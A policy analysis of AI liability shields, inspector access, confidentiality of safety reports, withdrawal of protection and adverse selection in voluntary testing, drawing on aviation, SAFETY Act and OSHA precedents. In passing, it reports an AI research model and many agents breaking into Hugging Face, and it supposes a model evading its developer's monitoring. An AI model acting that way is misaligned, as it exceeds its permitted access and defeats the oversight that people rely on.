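SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must keep the unredacted versions for five years and explain each redaction as far as the concerns behind it allow. SB 53 gives outsiders no procedure for challenging a redaction.

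The signed version of SB 813 contains no comparable promise of secrecy. It doesn't require anyone to send a developer's audit report to the state, so the state may have no copy to protect. In the text published by GovBuddy, an IVO may redact only its own reports about its methods, governance and funding. State officials must consider cybersecurity lapses when they decide whether to remove an IVO. If a developer told a jury that it had undergone an audit, Reyes would ask for the report, and the company would have no ground under SB 813 for withholding it.

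### The FRONTIER Act's rules on disclosure

The July text of the FRONTIER Act exempts IVOs' assessment reports and supporting materials from FOIA when the Under Secretary of Commerce receives them. A 2009 amendment to FOIA requires newer secrecy statutes to cite a particular paragraph of FOIA, but the bill cites only the section as a whole. A court would probably enforce the exemption anyway because its wording is plain, but requesters could use the missing citation to argue for disclosure.

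Secrecy protection has a larger gap for incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal-use risks. The U.S. House text requires officials to limit access to people who need to know, but includes no express FOIA exemption for these documents. To withhold them, the government would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one at issue in *Argus Leader*. This uncertainty weakens the bargain, because an incident report could be the document a developer most wants to keep private.

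The public does get a version of each IVO assessment. Within 30 days of receiving one, a very large developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material only as far as reasonably necessary to protect:

- trade secrets
- cybersecurity
- its risk-prevention mechanisms
- public safety or national security
- personal privacy

The list does not include embarrassment, but a company could stretch "risk-prevention mechanisms" to cover embarrassing information, because an account of a failed safeguard also reveals something about how the safeguard works.

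The bill improves on SB 53 by allowing disputed redactions to be reviewed. The US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide whether it is proper. Journalists, researchers and injured people can't request a review. The bill doesn't expressly order the company to restore the text if the redaction is found improper, although an improper redaction could expose the company to the bill's daily penalties. The review also doesn't cover redactions in the yearly compliance audits.

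State attorneys general may get less information than they need. One clause lets them opt in to receive IVO assessments, but another provides for sending them the redacted copy, and only federal officials have an express right to the full version. A state might therefore have to challenge a redaction without knowing what it hides.

Sharing information with states also risks making it public, because the bill's FOIA exemption doesn't cover state records laws. If Florida's attorney general received a developer's incident report, a newspaper could request it under the state's broad public-records law. The 2002 infrastructure act exempts the copies that states receive from such laws, and Congress could do the same here.

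No clause in the July text keeps assessment reports out of injury suits. The developer and the IVO must preserve the full reports and supporting materials for at least five years, so the evidence should still exist when somebody like Reyes sues. This helps victims, but it gives managers a reason to be guarded with assessors who record what they say.

The bill doesn't address attorney-client privilege either. A careful lawyer would advise the developer to withhold legal memos from an IVO, because plaintiffs might be able to obtain them once they were shared. Congress could copy the banking rule without much harm to Reyes, who had no right to those memos anyway. Keeping the assessment itself from her would be much harder to justify, because it could contain the best evidence that the company knew of the danger.

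Anthropic's June framework includes a useful check on what companies redact from their risk reports. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, evaluators who had read the full report would publish an opinion on whether the company's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. They could not disclose confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to criticise the company. METR did something similar when it reported that examples Anthropic had withheld lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring.

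### Whether confidentiality produces more reports

The case for confidential reporting draws heavily on aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew. The FAA set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over handling the reports in 1976. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

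Later experience also suggests that people report more when they trust the protection. Between 2006 and 2008, confidential reporting programmes for pilots lapsed at several airlines, including Delta and American, after disputes over whether managers could use the reports to discipline pilots. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the FAA also waives penalties for many accidental violations that pilots report promptly.

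The evidence is also more about individuals than companies. It strongly supports protecting AI engineers who report problems, as SB 53 tries to do, but gives weaker support for keeping companies' compulsory reports secret, since a legislature can fine companies that don't file them.

NASA also removes names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database, so other pilots can learn about the hazards. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI. An account of hundreds of agents breaking into a platform for sharing models would identify OpenAI even without its name.

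Critics of secret oversight can point to aviation too. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed to the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and the airline kept flying some of the planes for another week. The public learned of this only after two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. Confidential reporting had alerted the FAA to the problem, but outsiders couldn't see that the agency had failed to act.

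The same was true of Silicon Valley Bank, whose 31 open findings became public only after it failed. Nuclear oversight balances secrecy and disclosure better. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports on reactor safety, while the industry's institute keeps its evaluations confidential. Plant owners have accepted resident inspectors under those terms for decades, so intensive access doesn't require complete secrecy. AI inspectors would see more commercially valuable information and need to redact more, but they could still publish whether a company had fixed a serious weakness.

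### The secret federal testing framework

Under a voluntary federal framework, AI developers can let officials examine advanced models before release, but the public has been unable to check the framework's terms since August 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it.

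Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under FOIA and sued on 1 September. In the lawsuit, it described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

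On 30 October the administration refused to release the central documents, despite an agreement reached with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages:

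| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity law; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity law; commercial secrets |

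The government invoked commercial secrecy only for the messages, which it said drew on confidential customer lists. The framework is the government's own document, so protecting a developer's trade secrets doesn't explain withholding it. National security might justify hiding some passages, since a list of what officials test could show an attacker what they overlook. But the government said it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the 60 pages, a claim that a court could still reject.

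Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, supports rigorous testing but argues that the public shouldn't simply trust this administration to do it fairly, because it has retaliated against AI companies before. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell how closely officials examine models, what would make them object to a release, or whether they treat competitors alike. The government could answer many of these questions by publishing the kinds of access it receives, the number of models it has examined, and what it did about serious findings.

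The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make some government actions easier to check. The Commerce Secretary would have to publish every final emergency order, with redactions, and notify Congress within three days of issuing any emergency order. But a provisional order could stay unpublished for its full 45 days. A developer could also postpone the public report on a model if it supplied the model only under confidentiality terms for security reasons and gave the report to the Under Secretary. Some models could therefore be in use outside the company before the public knew they existed.

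## Withdrawing protection from a company that breaks the terms

Protection gives a company a reason to keep its side of the bargain only if the company can lose that protection by breaking the terms. A law can withdraw protection for future accidents, remove it for past ones (a clawback), or let a court set it aside in a particular lawsuit, and this choice determines which injured people can sue.

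### One hidden test and three victims

Suppose a developer is protected from injury claims from 1 January 2027, provided it shows inspectors every safety test. On 1 March a test reveals that its model will write code for attacking industrial controls, and managers hide the result. Maria Reyes, the warehouse worker, suffers her injury on 1 June. Inspectors discover the hidden test on 1 September, and the regulator withdraws the protection on 1 October. Criminals using the developer's models also injure one person in February and another in December.

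| Date of injury | Withdrawal for the future | Clawback to 1 March | Exception judged by a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cannot sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue, because the developer had hidden nothing yet |
| June (Reyes) | Cannot sue | Can sue | Can sue if she proves the concealment |
| December | Can sue | Can sue | Can sue after proving the concealment |

Withdrawing protection only for the future is a weak penalty. In the earlier valuation, protection saved the developer $120 million a year, and each day of delay to a release cost it $10 million. Losing protection for six months would therefore cost $60 million, as much as a six-day delay. If reporting the test would delay the release by more than six days, the developer would gain by hiding the test, even if it expected inspectors to find out.

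A clawback deters concealment better because it exposes the company to claims over accidents it might have prevented. But it can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong. If the shield also protected a hospital that used the model, the hospital could lose its protection because the developer lied. A law can avoid this by limiting the clawback to the company that broke the terms. The law should also extend the deadline for suing. Californians generally have two years to bring an injury claim, so Reyes would be too late if inspectors found the hidden test in 2030.

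An exception that a court applies doesn't depend on a regulator's willingness to act. However, Reyes would have to uncover the concealment herself, and a developer that hid the test from inspectors might also be able to hide it from her lawyers.

### The SAFETY Act's narrow exception

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism technology without fear of ruinous lawsuits after an attack. The Act covers equipment, software and services. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) reported only six approvals in the programme's first 16 months and 68 more in the next 14. The total has since grown into the hundreds.

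The act offers two levels of protection. *Designation* caps a seller's liability for an attack at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. The department can't demand more cover than the seller can reasonably buy, or so much that the cost unreasonably distorts the product's price. *Certification* requires a fuller review of the product's design and safety. It creates a presumption that the seller has the "government contractor defence", which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. A certified seller can use the defence even if its customer is a private business.

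A victim can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it submitted information for approval. The statute, reproduced in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), requires only "evidence" of this, but the department's rule requires clear and convincing evidence of a deliberate intent to deceive. Biagini (2015), in *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies*, welcomed later guidance that repeated this test. The exception still lets victims prove fraud on the agency, which patients injured by medical devices can't do.

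Applying the same terms to AI would not help Reyes. The developer hid its test two months after it received protection, so it had told no lies in its application. The person injured in December might lose too, because the SAFETY Act protects a product indefinitely if the seller sold it before the approval ended. The date of the sale therefore matters more than the date of the injury. That makes some sense for an airport scanner, which the seller can't easily take back, but much less for a model that the developer runs on its own servers and can change or switch off.

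A seller keeps its liability cap even if it drops the required insurance. Suppose the department requires $100 million of coverage, the seller lets the policy lapse, and an attack causes $400 million of harm. The victims can still claim no more than $100 million, and the seller may not have that much.

The Department of Homeland Security's interim regulations would have automatically ended a seller's protection if it made a "significant modification" to its product without approval. Companies objected that a plaintiff could later portray a routine change as significant and void their protection from the day they made it. The American Bar Association's public contract lawyers proposed that any termination should affect only later deployments, and the department largely agreed. Sellers must still report changes that take a product outside its approval, but protection never ends automatically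 or retroactively. If the department doesn't respond to a report within 60 days, the change counts as approved.

The companies had a fair complaint about routine changes, because a seller may not know a change is significant until something goes wrong. A developer that deliberately hides a test doesn't have that excuse.

### After the Las Vegas shooting

In October 2017 a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a music festival and killed 60 people. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel and the festival site, had hired a SAFETY Act-certified security company for the event. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing.

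MGM relied on the department's view that victims can sue only the seller of an approved technology, not its customers. The victims' lawyers answered that the security company had guarded the concert, not the hotel. MGM also needed the shooting to count as an "act of terrorism". The statute leaves that decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who had not made it.

MGM settled with the victims for $800 million, mostly from its insurers, so no court decided whether the act protected it or tested the fraud exception. The case suggests that liability protection with unclear limits can fail to give a company the certainty it wanted, while forcing injured people to argue over whether the protection applies before they can argue about who was careless.

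### Stolt-Nielsen and a broken promise

The Justice Department's experience with Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company, shows how hard it can be to withdraw a promise after a company has acted on it. The department promises not to prosecute the first member of a cartel that confesses and cooperates, and it made a conditional agreement to that effect with Stolt-Nielsen in January 2003. The agreement required the company to have taken prompt and effective action to end its part in the cartel after discovering it. Stolt-Nielsen supplied evidence, and two competitors pleaded guilty and agreed to pay fines totalling $62 million.

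The department then came to believe that a Stolt-Nielsen executive had kept colluding for months after the company's lawyer discovered the cartel. It revoked the agreement in March 2004, the first time it had revoked one. Stolt-Nielsen persuaded a judge to block an indictment, but an appeals court ruled in 2006 that the company could raise the agreement only as a defence after being indicted. The department indicted it that September. In November 2007 another judge heard the evidence, concluded that the company had not broken the agreement, and dismissed the indictment. The department did not appeal.

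The department's attempt to withdraw Stolt-Nielsen's protection took more than three and a half years and failed. By then the department had used the company's evidence against its competitors, and the company could not take that evidence back. A developer that had let inspectors in for two years could similarly argue that the public had already received most of what it was promised.

The comparison is limited because Stolt-Nielsen faced criminal charges and had a negotiated agreement. Courts would probably give less protection to a company losing a benefit under a civil statute. After losing the case, the department rewrote its standard letter in 2008 so that the company must prove it qualifies and can't challenge a revocation in court before the department charges it. An AI law could likewise make the developer prove that it met the terms, and state that past cooperation doesn't excuse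 later concealment.

### Removing the certifier

The AI bills deal mainly with certifiers that fail at their job, and have much less to say about developers that deceive them.

| | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, signed | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove a certifier? | The Attorney General | The Government Operations Agency | The Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Must the official act? | No | The agency will write the procedures by 2028 | Yes, after making any of six findings |
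| Main grounds | A misleading plan, systematic departures from it, lost independence, outdated methods, or significant harm from a certified model | Factors include misstatements, conflicts of interest, poor records and departures from standards | Similar to the March 2025 grounds, plus any failure to meet an IVO's duties under the bill |
| What does the developer lose? | Its defence, if its own certificate ends | Nothing | Its assessor, but not preemption |

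The March 2025 version of SB 813 also required certifiers to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. In the timeline, withdrawal would come too late for Reyes, because the model still held its certificate when she was injured on 1 June. Opponents told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a developer would stay protected while its certifier was starting to decertify it, or while the Attorney General was moving to remove the certifier. The bill's text didn't specify what would happen to a developer's certificate if its certifier lost its designation.

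The presumption that replaced the defence in May 2025 would have worked better for Reyes. She could have used the hidden test as evidence against the presumption, without waiting for anyone to revoke the certificate. Weaker relief therefore needs a less elaborate process for withdrawing it.

Under the signed law, the agency can suspend an IVO as well as remove it, which gives officials a milder penalty. But the developer has no certificate to lose, and its audit might remain useful in court even after the agency removes the IVO. The GovBuddy text's sentence on evidence requires only that the auditor worked to an identified standard, not that it still holds its designation.

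Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO loses its licence if the models it verified don't achieve acceptable safety, unless it identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This is a sensible test, and it encourages IVOs to put their warnings in writing. But an IVO's immunity from most lawsuits depends on whether it held a licence at the time of the assessment, so losing the licence later doesn't expose it to claims over its earlier work.

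Another ground for revocation could be too harsh to use. Read literally, the U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after finding any failure to comply with its duties, possibly even a report sent one day late. Officials might avoid making such a finding, particularly because the bill gives the developer no grace period to find a new IVO. The regulations could reduce this problem by requiring corrective action for small failures.

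### What a developer loses by refusing access

Because the July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves preemption in place, the main penalty for denying access is the fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill requires access "upon request", so the fine might depend on what the IVO had asked for. If the IVO had asked on 1 March for every safety test, the developer could owe up to $184 million by 1 September. If it had never asked, the developer might not have broken the access clause. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to volunteer any test that reveals a serious danger.

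The bill also creates something like a licence, since a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, address and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to cancel it if the company shuts out an IVO.

J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance guides, reproduces a federal rule that lets the Environmental Protection Agency suspend or revoke a vehicle's emissions certificate if the manufacturer denies an enforcement officer required access to certain facilities. The agency can do this even if the vehicle meets the emissions standards. The same principle should apply to AI inspection, because an official who can't look inside a company has no way to know whether it is safe.

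Hazardous materials rules offer another model. According to J. J. Keller's *§107.713 Approval modification, suspension or termination* (2026), the government can end an approval if the application was inaccurate or incomplete and officials would have refused it had they known the truth. The clause doesn't mention intent, so under a similar AI rule, a regulator could act on a test missing from an application without first proving why managers had left it out.

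Preemption restricts states, so it is harder to withdraw from one company, but Congress could suspend it for any developer that a court finds has denied access. Illinois could then enforce its audit law against that developer. The threat would work only if states kept such laws in force for companies that lost federal protection.

### Why officials hesitate

Officials have good reasons to avoid the harshest penalties. There are few frontier developers, and government agencies may depend on their models for defence or intelligence work. Hospitals and businesses that have built products on a model could suffer if it suddenly became unavailable. Bank regulators hesitate to end deposit insurance for similar reasons.

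The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Justice Department indicted it in 2002, leaving four large international accounting firms. In 2005, one of those four, KPMG, admitted to fraud over tax shelters. The department postponed the prosecution in return for $456 million and outside monitoring, partly to spare innocent employees and clients. The government could be similarly cautious about withdrawing protection from a frontier developer if only a few competitors could replace it.

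These concerns apply more strongly to an order that stops a model than to the loss of a liability shield. Without the shield, Reyes's suit could proceed while hospitals and agencies kept using the model.

The overseer may also want the industry to succeed. The Department of Homeland Security worried that uncertain protection would discourage companies from selling anti-terrorism technology and said it generally did not intend to attach conditions to its approvals. The Commerce Department, which would enforce the FRONTIER Act, also promotes American business and could be reluctant to act against a leading exporter.

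### Making withdrawal easier

Automatic suspension would spare officials the decision to act against a powerful company. The trigger should be a plain fact, such as keeping inspectors out for more than 48 hours, because the parties could argue for years over a term like "significant modification". The developer should still get a hearing within days, in case it kept inspectors out for a legitimate reason, such as a fire.

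Short terms would also help, because the company would have to keep showing that it deserved protection. Some companies wanted SAFETY Act designations to last at least ten years or never expire, but the Department of Homeland Security chose terms of five to eight years. A developer that updated its model every three weeks would produce more than 80 versions in five years, so protection for AI developers should last a year at most. However, an understaffed agency might renew each company's protection without reviewing it.

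The SAFETY Act has a better model for technology that is still in testing. The Department of Homeland Security can approve it for a limited time, normally no more than 36 months, and end the approval at will if safety concerns arise. The protection covers only attacks during that period. A developer that accepted those terms could hardly claim to have relied on permanent protection. But it would also value the protection less, and an administration could threaten to remove it for political reasons. Requiring published reasons and quick review by a judge would reduce that risk.

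Penalties should also grow with the seriousness of the breach. On the earlier figures, losing the shield for a month would cost the developer $10 million, which is reasonable for late records but far too little for hiding a danger. Concealment should bring a longer suspension and a clawback for any accident connected to what the company hid. Reyes could then sue over the attack in June, and the developer would have to prove that the missing test was unrelated to her injury.

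## Which developers join when oversight is voluntary

When companies can choose whether to accept inspection in return for relief, the terms determine which ones accept. Economists call it *adverse selection* when an offer mainly attracts the people or companies its maker least wants. For example, a health insurer that charges everyone the same price tends to attract customers who expect to be ill.

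### Three developers and two inspections

Suppose three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, may each join a scheme for a year. Alder is careful, Cedar is careless and Birch is in between. Each knows its own record, but the government doesn't. A developer joins if:

value of the shield > cost of delay and leaks + expected cost of damaging findings

As in the earlier valuation, the shield removes 60 per cent of a company's expected lawsuit costs, and a damaging finding costs the company $400 million. The government could offer either a light audit of released models or a thorough inspection that takes just as long but also covers internal records.

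| Invented figures, in $ million a year | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lawsuit costs | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Value of the shield | 30 | 90 | 180 |
| Delay and leaks | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Findings in a light audit (1%, 2.5% or 10% chance) | −4 | −10 | −40 |
| **Net gain with a light audit** | **−14** | **+40** | **+100** |
| Findings in a thorough inspection (2.5%, 10% or 50% chance) | −10 | −40 | −200 |
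| **Net gain with a thorough inspection** | **−20** | **+10** | **−60** |

Under the light audit, Cedar gains most from joining because the shield protects it from many lawsuits and auditors have only a one-in-ten chance of finding anything damaging. Alder stays out because few people would sue it anyway. The government would therefore protect the two riskier companies and learn little about either.

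Only Birch joins under the thorough inspection. Cedar stays out because it has too much to hide, and Alder still has too little to gain. Closer inspection without extra relief can drive companies away, but it can't attract one that refused the lighter version.

If members could also win government contracts worth $25 million a year in profit, a benefit unrelated to lawsuits, Alder would join under either inspection, while Cedar would still refuse the thorough one. Insurers and customers could then treat Cedar's absence as a warning. Under the light audit, all three developers would join, so outsiders could not use membership to tell them apart.

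The model assumes that companies know their own faults. A careless developer that hasn't noticed its problems might welcome inspectors, so selection may be weaker in practice than in the table.

### Chemical companies that checked themselves

In 1989 the main American chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Public trust in the industry had fallen, partly because of the accident that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association did not require outside verification of the results, and in the programme's first decade it expelled no members for falling short.

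King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the total with the emissions expected from a plant of that size in that part of the industry. Firms with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, in 1990. So were large firms and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

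Many of the firms belonged to the association before the programme existed, so that result doesn't prove that dirty firms joined to shield themselves from scrutiny. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they too had higher emissions for their size and sector than firms that stayed out. But they may have joined the association for other reasons, such as its lobbying.

Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, and they describe the finding as weakly supported. There is stronger evidence that the programme did not make members improve faster than other firms.

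King and Lenox suggest that a company could use its membership in a self-regulation program as evidence in court that it had followed accepted practice. A developer could use an audit under SB 813 similarly. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties, a role the NRC played for the nuclear industry's own inspection body.

### Workplaces excused from routine inspections

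The Voluntary Protection Programs of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) come closer to the AI bargain because they excuse members from routine inspections. OSHA reviews a worksite's safety system and admits the site if the system is exemplary. By 2009 the programmes covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers, according to EHS Today.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined OSHA's files on 30 sites in its voluntary safety programmes where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. It found no record in them of any action by the regional staff who ran the programmes. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009) reported that inspectors had found safety violations related to the deaths at some of the sites, including seven serious violations at one, and that some sites had stayed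 in the programmes after they no longer qualified.

The Labor Department's inspector general found similar problems in 2013. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*, 13 per cent of participants had stayed in the program despite injury rates above their industry's average or citations for breaking safety rules. OSHA's policy let sites with above-average injury rates stay for up to six years. The inspector general also checked a hand-picked sample of reported injury rates against the original records. ISHN, a safety magazine, reported that 60 per cent of the rates in the sample were wrong by more than half.

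OSHA replied that most member sites had exemplary systems. The 13 per cent figure is consistent with that, and suggests the review at entry kept out many bad workplaces. But OSHA later failed to remove sites that had got worse. Nobody knows whether membership reduced injuries, because the one study OSHA commissioned had a flawed design and too few responses, according to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*.

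An AI scheme would face the same problem sooner, because developers replace their models far more often than factories replace their machines.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union offers developers of general-purpose models a milder form of relief. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on these models, published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

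A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. Other developers must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing doesn't give a company immunity from fines or from claims by injured people.

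OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in full. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright terms an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the code and xAI's decision to sign only part of it are not clear evidence of adverse selection. Meta had fought European technology rules for years, so its refusal is weak evidence of how dangerous its models were. xAI's decision shows that a company will pick the parts it likes if a code allows it, although xAI did accept the chapter that matters most for safety.

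Refusing to sign also weakens oversight less than it would in a purely voluntary scheme, because the act binds every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties against developers whether or not they signed. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

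The Commission's promise to treat signatories as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment, expired on the same date. Four months is too short to judge whether signing will bring gentler enforcement. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

Signatories to the code agree to assess serious risks while they are still training a model. But the act's main duties concern models on the EU market, so an American developer could keep a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in largely outside European oversight.

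### American testing before release

In the United States, developers began sharing models with the government without legal protection in return. Anthropic and OpenAI made testing agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, often of models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

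This access is valuable, and granting it placed little burden on the companies. CAISI couldn't order changes. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So a company with serious problems had little reason to decline to join, like Cedar under the light audit.

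President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a broader voluntary framework. The government would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. Developers could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

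The order promises confidentiality but no protection from lawsuits, and it rules out compulsory licensing. In July, Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about what companies would gain by volunteering. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days proved too short. The administration finished the framework in August but has kept it secret.

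### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for every customer, three days after launching Fable 5. It restored access on 1 July.

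The department relied on export controls, which normally apply to goods or technology leaving the country. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the weights of such models stay on American servers and only access to their abilities crosses the border. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, which did not rest on any formal test or agreed threshold.

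OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general launch but said it limited the release at the government's request. On 8 July the administration reportedly approved a wider release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's earlier piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, makes the same case and argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer.

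It is fair to describe voluntary oversight in the summer of 2026 as licensing, because OpenAI waited for approval that no statute required. But a true licensing system also has published standards and a way to appeal, and the companies had neither.

### Whether pressure replaced relief

The threat gave companies a stronger reason to cooperate than the proposed relief would have. Using the earlier estimate of $10 million a day, an order that made a company lose a model for 19 days, as Anthropic did, would cost it $190 million, while the liability shield would save it $120 million a year.

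Pressure also doesn't fully explain why developers accept testing. Five leading developers had agreed to it before the order to Anthropic, so they didn't need that threat to agree. The threat gave the government control over when a company released a model.

The order was also a poor way to reward participation, since Anthropic had been sharing models with the government for almost two years when it was issued. If members of a testing scheme can still be penalised, companies learn to stay on good terms with officials, and joining the scheme is only one way to do that. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a defence contract, which made it harder to tell whether the order was motivated by safety concerns or retaliation. By late June some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting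 White House AI Policies* (2026).

The testers have since become less independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, which now has a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made another round of promises on 29 September by signing a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Meta had refused the European code, but it signed this accord, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Companies evidently find it easier to join a scheme whose terms they write. Basu (2026),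 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up those terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

Each of these signatories has until 31 December to hire outside auditors and form an internal team to monitor model safety, and until the end of January to set minimum standards for its technical controls. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that has not yet examined anything.

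### Whether testers saw internal models

Some of CAISI's evaluations covered advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026. The announcement doesn't specify whether the developers were about to release those models or were using them only internally. The agreements describe the work as testing before deployment, along with later assessments and research.

The June order lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is covered. But the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release, so they can't be scheduled for a model without one. OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face in July, weeks after the order, and nothing in the order's text would have led officials to examine it beforehand. A model that was poor at hacking but good at evading its developer's monitoring might not be covered. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios'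 *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Government pressure is especially weak on a company that keeps a model to itself, because there is no launch to delay and officials may not know the model exists. By contrast, the government could threaten Anthropic's sales because customers were using its models.

### Bringing in the developers that stay out

Requiring developers to join is the most direct remedy for adverse selection, because Cedar can no longer refuse. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order built much of what a workable system needs but should have made it mandatory. The President probably couldn't have done that alone, because, as Just Security points out, a permit system would have needed authority from a statute, and the order invoked none.

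The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes mandatory testing. It argues that voluntary testing already works and that any administration with the power to block models would eventually use it for political ends. The order to Anthropic lends weight to the second argument. But that order came under a voluntary system, which suggests that keeping testing voluntary doesn't prevent abuse. A statute could require every large developer to admit inspectors while strictly limiting when officials may stop a model.

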